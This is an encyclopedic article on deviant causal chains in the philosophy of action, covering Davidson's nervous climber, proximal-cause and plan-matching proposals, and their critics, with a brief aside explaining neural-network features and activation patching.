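# Deviant causal chains and the difference between acting for a reason and being caused by one

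## Reasons as causes and what makes a causal chain deviant

A causal chain is deviant when a reason causes the behaviour it supports, but the person does not act for that reason. The term comes from the philosophy of action, which studies what separates the things people do from the things that merely happen to them. Deviant chains are a problem for one account of this difference, the causal theory of action. According to that theory, behaviour is intentional action because mental states that make sense of it cause it in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry calls deviance the theory's most serious problem, and philosophers have not agreed on a solution.

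A cook who wants her stew to taste better and believes that sage would improve it has a reason to add sage. If someone bumps her elbow and the sage falls into the pot, the stew gets its sage, but her reason played no part. Suppose instead that the dinner matters so much to her that her wish to get the stew right makes her hand shake, and she drops the sage into the pot. Her reason has now caused the movement it supports, but she still has not acted for that reason, because she has not done anything. She acts for it only in the ordinary case, where she tips the sage in because she thinks it will help. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (2001) uses the stew and the bumped elbow in *Essays on Actions and Events* to show that acting for a reason takes more than having the reason while the right thing happens. The shaking hand shows that adding a causal connection between the two is not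 enough either.

### Davidson's account of 1963

Davidson set out the modern causal theory in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). Many philosophers of the time, influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein, held that giving someone's reason makes sense of what she did and has nothing to do with finding a cause. Davidson agreed that reasons make sense of actions but held that reasons also cause them.

Davidson's account has two parts, the first of which is about what a reason is. Whenever someone does something for a reason, she has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and believes that her action is of that kind. Davidson calls this pair the primary reason. The attitude may be a desire, a moral principle, a social convention or a passing fancy, and she need not think the action is a good idea. A man may have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without ever believing it would be worth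 doing. Together, the attitude and belief provide something in favour of the action from the agent's point of view.

A reason rationalizes an action only under a description. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man's wish to turn on the light is his reason for flipping the switch but not for alerting the prowler, although the flipping and the alerting are the same event.

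The second part of the account is that the primary reason causes the action. Davidson argues for this by pointing out that someone may do what she has a reason to do, but do it because of something else. A. I. Melden, one of his opponents, had suggested that we explain an action by describing its circumstances. For example, a driver approaching a turn knows that he ought to signal and that raising an arm is the way to do it, and he raises his arm. Davidson replies that all of this could be true and still leave open why the driver raised his arm, since he might have been waving to a friend.

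The point is clearest when someone has two reasons and acts on only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either desire, together with the matching belief, would make sense of the trip, but Larry went only for the haircut. If a reason explained an action just by making sense of it, both pairs would explain the trip equally well. On Davidson's view, they differ because one pair caused Larry to go and the other did not. Philosophers now call the demand for a non-causal account of this difference Davidson's Challenge.

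The challenge does not prove that reasons are causes. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, observes that the main argument for causes is the lack of any real alternative. Davidson says much the same, that without a satisfactory alternative, the causal scheme is the one that promises to explain the connection between reasons and actions. A good alternative would therefore weaken the argument, and some philosophers think explanations that appeal to the agent's goals provide one.

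Someone can accept the argument without drawing all of Davidson's conclusions from it. Alvarez (2013), in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*, separates the claim that reason explanations are causal from the claim that the reason is itself a mental state that causes the action. Some causalists accept only the first. They hold that the "because" in "she did it because" is causal, whatever reasons turn out to be. The second claim is open to doubt. If someone waters her plants at dusk because water evaporates quickly in bright sunshine, her reason seems to be a fact about water rather than a state of her mind. This dispute has limited bearing on deviance, because she must still be aware of the fact to act on it, and her awareness could cause the watering by a deviant route.

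Davidson also answered an objection that many then thought decisive. Melden argued that a cause must be distinct from its effect, but the wish to signal a turn is logically tied to the action of signalling, so the wish cannot cause the action. Davidson replied that logical ties hold between descriptions, while causation holds between events however anyone describes them. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic alone, but the event it describes as the cause still caused the fire. The encyclopedia gives the example of sunburn, which must by definition be caused by the sun, even though the sun's shining and the burn are distinct.

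### Why a causal formula invites counterexamples

Without its details, the theory has a simple form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it as the general shape of any reductive causal theory, one that tries to say what action is without using the idea of action:

*Behaviour B is an intentional action if and only if mental states S caused B.*

Davidson's Challenge supports the claim that every intentional action has such causes. Deviant chains count against the converse, that whatever has such causes is an intentional action.

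The formula requires that S cause B, but causes commonly work through intermediate events, and the formula places no limit on what these may be. Whatever S and B a theory proposes, one can therefore construct a counterexample by choosing an event M that S could cause, that could in turn cause B, and that is no part of doing something on purpose, such as a tremor, a faint, or a shove from a bystander. In a story where S causes M and M causes B, B is an intentional action according to the formula, but hardly anyone who hears the story will agree.

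The recipe does not depend on what S is, so neither adding more mental states to S nor requiring an intermediate step will block it. Suppose the theorist requires that S first produce some further state L, perhaps a desire to make that very movement, and that L then produce B. M could then occur either between S and L or between L and B. Davidson recognized this, saying that if we add a further want, we still have to ask how the first states caused it and how it caused the movement.

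The formula doesn't restrict how reasons must cause behaviour. Davidson uses the phrase "in the right way" as a placeholder for the missing restriction. When he wrote the 1963 paper, he thought he could eventually spell the phrase out without circularity, but by 1973 he despaired of doing so. If the right way is just whichever way makes the behaviour intentional, the formula is circular, so it is true but uninformative.

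Keil argues in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* that defining the right way as the normal way does not help as it stands, because nothing in nature distinguishes normal chains from deviant ones. He compares the side effects of a medicine, which are chemically like any other effects and count as side effects only because nobody wanted them. Similarly, the tremor that drops the sage breaks no law of physiology. If the chain is deviant, it deviates from some standard other than the laws that govern its links, and a theory of action has to specify that standard.

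Deviant chains damage Davidson's position less than they may seem to. Speaks points out that the 1963 paper offers only necessary conditions for acting intentionally, and a footnote in the reprinted version disclaims anything more. A deviant chain therefore doesn't refute anything Davidson asserted there, but it does weaken his criticism of his opponents. He had complained that they left the "because" unexplained, and Speaks asks whether deviance leaves Davidson's own "because" unexplained too. It seems to be half explained, since causation distinguishes the haircut from the cream soda but not the cook who adds sage from the cook who drops it.

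### Primary and secondary deviance

A causal chain can be deviant at either of two stages. In primary deviance, the deviance occurs between the mental state and the bodily movement, so the movement is not an intentional action. Examples are the cook with the shaking hand and Davidson's climber, the case that made the problem famous, whose wish to be rid of a weight unnerves him so much that he lets go. In secondary deviance, the deviance occurs between an intentional action and its result, so the agent does not bring about the result intentionally. Suppose the cook adds sage on purpose to improve the stew, but the sage is stale and tastes of nothing. The clatter of the jar brings her brother into the kitchen, and he adds a glass of wine, which improves the stew. Her action caused the improvement she wanted, but she did not improve the stew intentionally.

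We can use Davidson's point about descriptions to distinguish secondary from primary deviance. The deviance is secondary if there is some description, such as "tipping in the sage", under which the agent did something intentionally, and primary if there is none.

The literature has several names for this distinction. Keil lists John Bishop's "basic" and "nonbasic" deviance, Alfred Mele's "primary" and "secondary", Myles Brand's "antecedential" and "consequential" waywardness, and Davidson's "internal" and "external" chains. These pairs do not all divide cases in the same way, and Davidson's is the most likely to mislead. In a case Keil cites from Ralf Stoecker, a man tries to cure his nausea with an injection. The substance is useless, but he hurts himself so badly with the needle that he vomits, and the vomiting cures him. The deviation occurs inside his body, but it is secondary because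 he gave himself the injection on purpose.

Which kind of deviance counts against a theory depends on what the theory is meant to define. Both kinds provide counterexamples to an account of doing some particular thing intentionally, such as improving a stew. If the account covers only what it is to act intentionally at all, secondary deviance doesn't count against it, since the cook who tipped in the stale sage still acted intentionally.

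### Why intentions joined beliefs and desires

In 1963 Davidson thought that the word "intention" did not name a state of the agent. On his view, saying that James went to church with the intention of pleasing his mother redescribes his action in terms of its primary reason. Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention*, calls this approach the desire-belief model and describes it as reducing intentions to certain desires and beliefs.

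Davidson gave up the view that citing an intention only redescribes an action, because people can intend to do something without having begun to do it. He called this pure intending. Someone may intend to build a squirrel house and never buy a plank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of a person who intends to write a book review but has not yet opened the book. Since there is no action to redescribe in these cases, the intention must be a state in its own right. If that state exists before an action, there is little reason to think it vanishes when the action starts. A man who has written only the "a" of "action" still intends to write the remaining letters, much as he intended to write the whole word a moment earlier.

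An intention also differs from a strong desire. Davidson gives the example of wanting to go to London next week but not intending to, because the trip would interfere with other things he wants more. On his later view, a desire corresponds to the judgement that an action is good in some respect, while an intention corresponds to the judgement that it is the thing to do, given everything the agent believes. Michael Bratman objects that this account misses the role of intentions in settling what to do. A person who judges two holidays equally attractive may still have to settle on one before she can book a hotel, and she does so by forming an intention.

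Most causal theorists now hold that a desire and a belief cause an intention, which then causes the movement. This describes how people act better, but it still allows deviance. Keil notes that one need only move the accident later in the story. The cook might decide to add the sage immediately, and that decision might make her hand shake.

### What a neural network contains

An artificial neural network also has internal states that affect what it does, and one can ask by what route they affect it. Networks like those behind current chatbots turn an input into an output through a long calculation in layers, with each layer using numbers from earlier ones. Training fixes the network's weights, which are the numbers it applies to every input. The calculation also produces activations, which are intermediate numbers specific to each input.

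A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that stands for some property of the input, such as the text being in French. This means roughly that the feature is strong when the property is present and weak when it is absent. It does not imply that the network believes or wants anything. Researchers speak of directions because a single activation seldom stands for a property by itself. In a layer with just two activations, the direction for French might be (0.6, 0.8). The strength of the feature is then the sum of each activation multiplied by the matching number. Activations of (3, 4) give 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, a strong French signal. Activations of (4, −3) give 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, although the numbers are just as large. Real layers have thousands of activations, but the arithmetic is the same.

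A language model's output is a score for every word or piece of a word that could come next. The standard way to turn these scores into probabilities is to raise the number *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each score, then divide each result by the sum of the results. If only two words were possible, with scores of 2 and 0, their probabilities would be about 88% and 12%. A feature's pathway is the sequence of internal computations through which it affects these scores.

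Researchers can also intervene in the network's computation more precisely than anyone can intervene in a cook's thinking. They overwrite an activation and let the remaining layers run on the new value. Adding (3, 4) to the activations (4, −3), for example, gives (7, 1) and raises the French feature from 0 to 5 without changing the input text. In activation patching, the replacement values come from the network's activity on a different input. If the score for a French word then rises, the change to the activations caused the rise. That result alone does not identify the pathway, because many different computations in the later layers could have produced the same increase.

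## The nervous climber and the demand for a direct cause

Davidson told the climber's story in "Freedom to Act" (1973), an essay defending the view that a person's freedom to do something is a causal power, as solubility is a causal power of salt. He tried to capture this view in a formula: someone can do a thing intentionally if he would do it given desires and beliefs that make sense of it. He used the climber to show what goes wrong with any such formula.

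The climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. Together, this want and this belief give him a primary reason for letting go. He has not chosen to let go, but the want and belief unnerve him so badly that his hold loosens. Davidson does not explain why they unnerve him. Magill, in *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*, suggests that it is the climber's awareness of what he is thinking of doing. On this account, the want and belief cause the awareness, the awareness makes him nervous, and his nervousness loosens his hold.

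The climber's reason caused him to loosen his grip, which he knew would get him what he wanted. It did, but he did not let go intentionally. The man who unknowingly alerted a prowler at least flipped the light switch on purpose. Keil points out that the climber did nothing comparable, because loosening one's grip out of nervousness is not intentional under any description. He did not relax his fingers on purpose, just as he would not have if the cold had numbed them.

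### When the climber has made up his mind

This climber had only a want and a belief, but even if he had also intended to let go, he might not have done so intentionally, because an intention can unnerve someone as easily as a wish can. Magill recalls Harry Frankfurt's example of a man at a party who has to signal the start of a robbery by spilling his drink. He intends to spill it, but when the moment comes he is so nervous that his hand trembles and he spills it by accident.

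The problem may be the delay, which gives the man at the party time to grow nervous about what he intends. The American philosopher Alfred Mele distinguishes distal intentions, which are for later, from proximal intentions, which are for now. A climber who decides to let go at the next ledge has a distal intention and plenty of time to grow nervous, while one who decides to let go immediately has a proximal intention and hardly any time.

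Mele's variations on the case, which Keil lists, suggest that a causal chain can become deviant with hardly any gap between intention and movement. The intention to let go now might unnerve the climber before his brain sends any signal to his hand. The signals might set out and unnerve him but never reach the muscles. Or they might arrive, and the first movement of his fingers might unnerve him so much that he loses his grip. Mele denies that the climber performs the action of dropping his partner in any of these versions. The last is the hardest to judge, because the climber did start to move his fingers. But his loss of grip was not what Mele calls a "direct ballistic continuation" of that movement, as the end of a throw is of its start.

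### The proximal-cause proposal

If nervousness spoils an action by coming between the intention and the movement, an obvious remedy is to require that nothing come between them. Myles Brand put this by saying that there can be "no causal space" between the mental state and the start of the physiological chain. A simple version of the proposal is:

*A bodily movement is an intentional action if and only if an intention to make it now is the proximal cause of the movement, or of the physiological process that produces it.*

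A proximal cause produces its effect with no further relevant event in between. The formula mentions the physiological process because an intention can move a finger only through nerves and muscles. Löhrer (2006), in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, explains how Mele's account allows for this process. Forming a proximal intention is an event in the brain, and Mele counts the causal beginning of an action as part of the action. The climber's letting go would therefore start in his brain, and the signals travelling down his arm would be part of the action rather than events between the intention and the action.

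Other philosophers have focused on how long the intention lasts. John Searle required "continuous efficacy of intentional content", meaning that the intention must keep producing the movement as the movement the agent intends. Dorothy Mitchell required that an earlier intention persist into the time of acting, and Keil credits Irving Thalberg with a similar suggestion. If the intention accompanies the movement, there seems to be no moment at which nervousness could take over.

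Both versions give the right result for Davidson's climber, who had no intention, and for the man at the party, whose nervousness came between his intention and the movement of his hand. It is harder to define what counts as coming between an intention and a movement.

### What counts as in between

Taken strictly, the proposal rules out every action. John Bishop asked whether the idea of a proximal cause makes any more sense than that of proximate points on a line. Between any two points on a line there is always another, and if causal processes are also continuous, there is always a further event between a cause and its effect, so nothing is the proximal cause of anything.

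The word "relevant" in Brand's proposal is meant to rule out an intervening attack of nervousness but allow the nerve impulses between the brain and the hand. But the proposal needs some principle for telling them apart. Keil complains that the proposal excludes many clear cases of intentional action, and that Brand should have spelled out exactly what must not happen in the meantime. It would be circular to answer that nothing must happen that stops the movement from being intentional.

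Schlosser, in *Bending it Like Beckham*, offers a better answer by distinguishing levels of explanation. Everyday psychological explanations mention intentions, actions and states such as nervousness, while nerve impulses appear only in lower-level explanations. In ordinary action, nothing at the everyday level comes between the intention and the movement, but in the climber's case, nervousness does. Schlosser uses this answer to defend his own condition, that the mental state must cause the movement in virtue of its content. A wish to let go must cause the climber to let go because of what it is a wish for, not merely because it is upsetting. A defender of proximal causes can accept the answer without accepting this condition.

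Requiring a direct cause does not save the proposal, because an intention might cause a spasm directly. Bishop objected to Mitchell that even an intention that accompanies the movement could, "at the very last minute", make the agent move involuntarily in just the way he intended. Suppose a climber with a damaged nervous system decides to let go now, and the brain activity that constitutes his decision leaks into the wrong pathway and sets off a spasm that opens his hand. He is calm, and no psychological state comes between his intention and the movement, but opening his hand is not something he did. He might well notice this, since Bishop suggests that such agents could lack the normal sense of controlling their movements.

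A defender of the direct-cause requirement could say that a spasm is not the kind of thing the climber intended. Schlosser could say that the climber's intention did not cause the spasm in virtue of its content, since a decision to tighten his grip might have caused a spasm in the same way. That seems right, but it no longer relies on directness. It distinguishes the spasm from an action by whether the movement depends on what the agent intends, which is the idea behind sensitivity conditions.

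The proposal also fails to secure an earlier link in the chain, between the climber's wish and his intention. Suppose that his wish to be rid of the weight terrifies him, and that in his terror he decides to free his hand so that he can clutch the rock. He lets go intentionally, and his intention directly causes the movement. His wish to be rid of the weight caused him to let go and would have made sense of his doing so, but his actual reason was to get hold of the rock. A direct link between intention and movement may help to explain what makes behaviour intentional, but it cannot by itself explain what makes it behaviour for a particular reason. Davidson saw that a further want would leave two links unexplained, and the link between wish and intention is the first of them.

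Magill doubts that a direct enough intention could be a reason. We think of reasons as considerations for or against an action, and an intention that leads to movement before the agent has time to think comes too late to be one. A causalist can answer that the intention need not be a further reason, because it only carries out the action that the agent's earlier reasons supported. This is a fair answer, but it makes the link between those reasons and the intention matter even more.

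Magill's own solution keeps the idea that the right cause cannot unnerve the agent, but drops the idea that this cause is an intention. People become nervous about what they are aware of, so he proposes a mechanism that triggers action without our being directly aware of its operation. It responds to our intentions, desires and judgements, and training and habit affect how it responds. Since the climber cannot be aware of the mechanism operating, its operation cannot unnerve him, and his nervousness opens his hand without involving it. This handles the climber case well, but the account relies mostly on the requirement that the mechanism be "suitably responsive" to the agent's attitudes. We cannot work out from Magill's remarks about awareness what counts as suitable when the mechanism itself misfires.

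### Sehon's objection and Mele's reply

Scott Sehon, an American philosopher who thinks that we explain actions by their goals, not their causes, has criticized Mele's proposal since 1997. Löhrer presents Sehon's main objection using one of Mele's own examples. A philosopher intends to distract his commentator by knocking over a glass of water. The intention makes him so nervous that his hand twitches and knocks the glass over. Mele would say that the nervousness fills a causal gap that a proximal intention would have closed. But if intentions are events in the brain, so is nervousness. Described in terms of neurons, the deviant chain is a series of physical events with no gap, just like the normal chain. Sehon therefore asks why only some of these physical events should belong to an intentional action.

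Mele had already answered in 1992 that the nervous state does not belong to an action, because it deprives the agent of guidance and control over his behaviour. The twitch is therefore not an action. He added that a non-action cannot refute a theory about which actions are intentional. This last point is correct, but it protects only a theory that takes for granted which events are actions. The causal theory is supposed to explain that too, so it has to explain what control is. Bishop held that a satisfactory causal analysis must not refer to actions or exercises of control, because these are what it sets out to analyse.

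Mele later tried to describe a kind of control in purely physical terms. He imagined Promethean agents, who are much like human beings but have a known design. When a Promethean agent forms a proximal intention, it signals to the motor cortex which kind of action to perform, and the motor cortex turns this into specific instructions to particular muscles. Nervousness carries no such instructions, and any outside interference with the process shuts the motor system down. Nervousness might therefore keep a Promethean climber's hand closed, but it could not open it. If he intends to drop his partner, he will either do so intentionally or not do it at all.

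Mele leaves open whether human beings are built like this. The example is useful even if they are not, because Sehon concludes that causal terms can never capture what it is to direct behaviour at a goal. That conclusion looks too strong if one can describe even an imaginary creature whose intentional movements are exactly those that follow a certain physical route. The question is whether Mele has described such a creature without assuming what he needs to explain.

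Löhrer thinks the design probably excludes too much. He draws on an observation by George Wilson, another critic of causal theories, that nervousness does not always spoil an action. Some athletes need the excitement of a competition to do their best, and some choir singers need the tension of a concert to stay in tune. In *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*, Löhrer (2016) adds the example of people who perform at their full capacity in an exam only because the intention to do so excites them. All of these people act intentionally, although their intentions produce their actions partly through nervousness.

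Mele could allow for such cases by requiring only that the intention send its own signals to the muscles, whatever else it causes. The singer's nervousness would then sharpen a performance that her intention was already producing, while the climber's nervousness takes the place of such a performance. This distinction is sensible, but it means that nervousness does not count as interference just because of the kind of state it is. It interferes with the climber and helps the singer, and it is hard to explain why without mentioning that the singer remains in control.

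Löhrer also uses an example of Sehon's against the design, in which a pianist plays a very fast run. She plays it intentionally, even if her intention no longer has any effect while her fingers are moving. If Promethean signals stop when the intention does, a Promethean pianist would break off in the middle. This objection is weaker, because an intention could start a practised sequence that then runs by itself, and Mele already allows that a movement can continue ballistically from its beginning. The example is more damaging to Searle, who required the intention to remain effective throughout.

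Sehon also objects to the word "normal", which Mele uses to describe the right route. If a normal route is one that leads to goal-directed behaviour, the account is circular. If it is the most frequent route, we would have to count cases to identify it, and the most frequent route might be the wrong one. A species of very anxious climbers might usually drop their partners by accident, but the frequency of these accidents would not make them intentional. Mele grants that nothing in Davidson's example is abnormal from the standpoint of physics.

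*Free Will and Action Explanation*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports that a chapter of Sehon's 2016 book again argues that the proposed solutions to deviance fail. Mele, whose solution Sehon criticizes, has since rejected the criticism. Other philosophers hope that research on movement will fill in the missing step. *Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?* reviews theories on which the right causal route passes through motor representations, low-level mental states that specify movements. These theories face what Stephen Butterfill and Corrado Sinigaglia call the interface problem. The content of an intention can be stated in a sentence, such as "I will let go", but the content of a motor representation cannot, so it is unclear how the intention leads to the right motor representation. Until someone explains this, the theories add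 a step to the causal chain without saying how the intention must be connected to it.

### Davidson's reasons for giving up

Davidson would not have expected any of this to succeed. He despaired of spelling out the right way for reasons to cause an action because he had an argument that a complete account was impossible, not just because attempts had failed.

Davidson thought that if we could list every condition needed to rule out the wrong causal chains, we would no longer need to mention causes. We could instead state a law of behaviour, that whenever these conditions hold, there is an intentional action of a certain type. He called the mention of causality "a cloak for ignorance", since we resort to it when we lack detailed and accurate laws.

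Davidson did not believe there could be such a law. Paul Churchland had proposed one, roughly that a person will do something if he wants a certain result, believes that doing it is the best way to get that result, has no overriding want, and knows how and is able to do it. Davidson replied that we can tell a want is overriding only from the fact that it overrides. Besides, someone may have the want and the belief but never put the two together. A serious law would have to replace these loose mental terms with physical or behavioural ones. But Davidson had argued elsewhere that no strict laws connect the mental with the physical, so this attempt would also fail.

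The weak point in this argument is the inference that an account of the right causal route would give us a law. A definition of sunburn lets us identify which burns are sunburns, those that the sun's radiation causes, without predicting when someone will burn. Similarly, an account of the right route might let us identify which movements are intentional actions once they have happened, without predicting that anyone with a given reason will act. Davidson's best reply would be that we can describe the sun's effect on skin in physical terms, whereas we know how to pick out the right route from a reason to an action only in mental terms. That may be true, but it is a claim about the vocabulary available to us, and Mele uses his Promethean agents to try to show that it is false.

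### What the climber's chain deviates from

Keil defends Davidson's position, which he calls defeatism. He argues against leaving the details to science, as Alvin Goldman had suggested when he said that it is unfair to expect a philosophical analysis to supply the neurophysiology of action. Keil answers that scientists could not look for what deviant chains have in common until someone had told them which chains were deviant, and that identifying those chains requires the language of intentions. Even then, the physical processes might have nothing in common except that philosophers had found them problematic. David Armstrong had compared deviance to a malfunction in a computer, but the climber's reasoning works properly.

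Keil asks what deviant chains deviate from, if not the laws of nature. They do not seem to deviate from the climber's plan either. Keil quotes Ralf Stoecker's remark that the climber had no expectations about why his grip would loosen "and consequently no false ones". Keil compares intentions to novels, which leave many details open. Flaubert does not say whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, so there is no fact about it, whereas every real shoulder either has a mole or does not. Real events likewise fill in the details that an intention leaves open, sometimes in ways that horrify the agent without contradicting anything he had in mind.

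Keil concludes that we can identify the deviation only afterwards, when the agent looks back and says, "I didn't mean to do it like that." This makes his original intention more specific in the light of what happened, and the deviant chain departs from what would have fulfilled that more specific intention. What he says must match the answer he would have given beforehand if someone who knew the future had asked him. Keil's account does not help a causal theorist, who holds that the agent's attitudes cause the movement, because a judgement made after the movement cannot be one of its causes.

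This answer works better for people whose actions have unexpected results than for the climber. Davidson's original climber never formed an intention, so he has none to make more specific. Suppose a more callous climber would have said beforehand that he didn't care how his hand came to open. If nervousness then opened it, he would not object, but he still would not have let go intentionally. Keil doubts that intentions that accept any causal route deserve the name, because they would blur the distinction between what we do and what happens to us. He is right about the distinction, but his answer was supposed to explain it.

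Keil also admits that science may be able to help with cases like the climber's. If Mele is right, primary deviance involves a recognizable physical disturbance between the intention and the muscles. In secondary deviance, everything in the agent's body may work as it should. Davidson thought deviance inside the agent was the insurmountable problem, and Keil thinks the reverse. Keil's defence of Davidson is therefore least convincing for the climber, the example that led Davidson to despair.

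### Whether a general criterion is needed

Tännsjö (2009) argues in *On deviant causal chains* that the search for a general criterion was a mistake. As Schlosser quotes him, each type of action "carries its own criteria of rightness". For the climber, control of his hand movements is crucial. Many of a kicker's leg movements do not respond to any wish to move in that way, so it is enough that his desire to kick the ball causes them. Curving a free kick as the footballer David Beckham did has different requirements again. Tännsjö believes we have a clear enough feel for what each of these actions requires.

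Schlosser replies that nobody required each small movement within a kick to respond to the agent's intention. Likewise, the climber could let go on purpose without intending the movement of each finger joint. Schlosser also does not think that the free kick calls for a special criterion. A trained player has more control over the ball than most people, though less than she has over many of her other actions, and the difference is one of degree. His most damaging point is that Tännsjö never says what the separate criteria are.

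Tännsjö is surely right that people can sort most cases without a formula, but this ability is a reason to suspect that the criteria have something in common. When someone invents a new skateboarding trick, spectators can tell at once whether a skater has performed it or fallen into it, although nobody has given them a criterion for that trick. The one criterion Tännsjö does state, that the climber should control his hands, uses the notion that causal theorists were trying to explain, so a long list of such criteria would be no more of a reduction than a single one.

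### What the causal theory would lose

Barry (2009), in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, distinguishes two claims that are often conflated in the debate. The first is that we explain an intentional action by citing the agent's goals, purposes or reasons as its causes. The second is that we can reduce talk of goals and purposes to terms that do not mention them. If nobody can specify the right way for reasons to cause an action, the second claim is false, or at least nobody can carry out the reduction. Barry argues that only the first claim is essential to a causal theory, and that Davidson seems to have held it without the second.

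Davidson did claim a different kind of reduction, which he called "ontological" rather than definitional. He had not defined acting with an intention, but he thought he had shown that it requires no mysterious act of will in addition to the agent's attitudes and the action. Deviant chains do not refute this claim, because a climber who drops his partner on purpose may differ from the nervous climber only in how his attitudes are connected to the loosening of his grip.

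Keil thinks the theory also loses much of its claim to explain. The nervous climber's belief and desire cause his movement without making sense of it as something he did for a reason, so causing a movement is not enough to explain it. Löhrer adds a difficulty specific to Davidson, who held that causal laws apply to events only under physical descriptions. On this view, if a reason caused an action, it follows that some physical event caused it, but not which of the agent's reasons that event was.

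These objections weaken the causal theory's claim to explain acting for a reason, but they do not refute it. The nervous climber's hand opens because he wants to be rid of the weight, and so does the hand of a climber who drops his partner on purpose, but only the second climber has this as his reason for opening it. The causal claim therefore leaves out part of what we learn when we learn someone's reason. It may still be necessary to the explanation, since a want that had no effect on the climber could hardly be the reason he let go.

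A causal theorist could accept all this and treat acting for a reason as a kind of causing that people can recognize but cannot define. This is a respectable position, since many useful concepts have no definition. But it would help least in unfamiliar cases, where people are unsure what to say and most want a criterion. One such case is the climber whose fingers had already begun to open when he lost his nerve.

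## The killer and the stampeding pigs: results that come about off plan

A causal chain can also go wrong after the agent has acted. Just before he introduces the climber in "Freedom to Act", Davidson describes a man who tries to kill someone by shooting at him. The shot misses widely but stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. Davidson asks whether we want to say that the man killed his victim intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as clear that he did not.

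This is secondary deviance, because the man fired intentionally and did so because he wanted his victim dead. On Davidson's view he also killed his victim, just as the man who flipped a light switch alerted a prowler. But unlike that man, the killer got the result he wanted, so a causal theorist needs some other ground for denying that he brought it about intentionally.

### Matching the plan

One ground is that the killer had a plan, and there were no pigs in it. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser made this idea part of an analysis of intentional action in 1994, which Di Nucci cites as an example of a full set of necessary and sufficient conditions. The part that deals with secondary deviance is roughly this:

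*Someone who brings about a result by doing something else brings it about intentionally only if events follow her plan.*

The condition works well on simple cases. In one of Barry's examples, Robyn wants her cat off the windowsill and waves her hand in its face, because that usually makes it run away. Before the cat notices her hand, the waving brings down a badly installed ceiling fan, and the crash frightens the cat off the sill. Robyn waved intentionally but did not move the cat intentionally, because she planned for it to run from her hand and it ran from the fan instead.

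It is harder to say how closely events must follow the plan. No killer plans which ribs the bullet will pass between, and if a breeze carries it two inches to the left and it kills anyway, he has still killed intentionally. So events can match a plan that leaves details open, as long as they don't conflict with anything in it. But the same plan can be described in more or less detail. Sousa, Holbrook and Swiney (2015), in *Moral asymmetries in judgments of agency withstand ludicrous causal deviance*, discuss a story in which John aims at his aunt's heart, his hand slips, and the bullet bounces off a rock into her heart. Events conflicted with his plan if it was for the bullet to fly straight to her, but not if it was for a bullet from his rifle to hit her heart. Both descriptions are true of what John had in mind, so whether events matched his plan depends on which description we use.

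Plans with few details make the condition too easy to meet. A woman can turn on a lamp intentionally without knowing how switches work, and her whole plan may be to press the switch and get light. Suppose the switch is dead, but its click wakes her husband, who turns on the lamp. Events match her plan, yet she did not turn on the lamp intentionally. A defender could reply that her plan also includes her assumption that the switch would work the lamp. That seems reasonable, but it adds things to the plan that she never thought about. The only obvious way to decide what to add is to ask which routes to the light would count as her turning it on intentionally, which is what the appeal to her plan was supposed to explain.

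An outcome can match a person's plan even when the person is mistaken about the situation. Quillien and German (2021), in *A simple definition of ‘intentionally’*, retell a story by Mele and Fiery Cushman about a strong bowler named Earl. His friends tell him that the pins are 200-pound metal fakes, and he bowls as hard as he can with hardly any hope of knocking them down. The pins turn out to be ordinary wood, and they all fall. Earl was wrong about the pins and his chances, but he knocked them down with the ball, as he had planned. Readers overwhelmingly agreed that he did so intentionally, with an average rating of 6.36 on a scale from 1 to 7.

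Lucky successes show that following a plan is not enough for acting intentionally. Barry imagines Andy, a terrible basketball player who thinks he can make a free throw by hurling the ball wildly into the air. His shot veers off, an onlooker falls over laughing and hits a switch, and a fan blows the ball into the hoop. The plan-match condition rightly excludes this case. But if the wild throw drops straight in, without the onlooker or the fan, everything goes as Andy planned, and he still seems to have been lucky rather than to have made the shot intentionally.

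Mele and Moser could exclude Andy because they also required skill. Quillien replies in *Luck and intentional action* that skill cannot be all that matters. In experiments by Ericson and colleagues, people were more likely to say that a girl intentionally got a pink gumball from a machine if most of its gumballs were pink, even though getting one takes no skill whatever the mix.

### Why a plan cannot repair primary deviance

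Barry tells a second story about Robyn and the cat. Robyn intends to wave her hand, but she remembers that the cat lashes out when anyone makes it move. Thinking about what she intends unnerves her, and her hand shakes. The cat sees this and leaps from the sill. From the moment her hand moves, events go as she planned, because she meant the cat to run from a moving hand.

The mismatch, if there is one, is that Robyn planned to wave her hand and did not. But waving is an intentional action, and a causal theory is supposed to explain what makes a movement one. If the theorist describes the plan without mentioning action, as a plan for her hand to move back and forth, the shaking may match it perfectly. People do not usually plan the route from their intentions to their muscles, since they know almost nothing about it. The same goes for the climber, whose hand opened without any plan.

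Barry suggests that both of Robyn's stories conflict with her intention. He draws on the common view that intentions refer to themselves, so that Robyn intends to wave her hand partly because of that very intention. But this does not rule out the shaking, because her intention did cause her hand to shake. The theorist would have to add that she intends the intention to work in the right way, which is the notion the theorist needed to explain.

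### How people judge off-plan results

Psychologists have asked non-philosophers about such cases, though often about blame rather than intention. For *Causal deviance and the attribution of moral responsibility*, Pizarro, Uhlmann and Bloom (2003) ran four studies and found that people gave less blame and less praise when someone intended a result and caused it, but by an unusual route.

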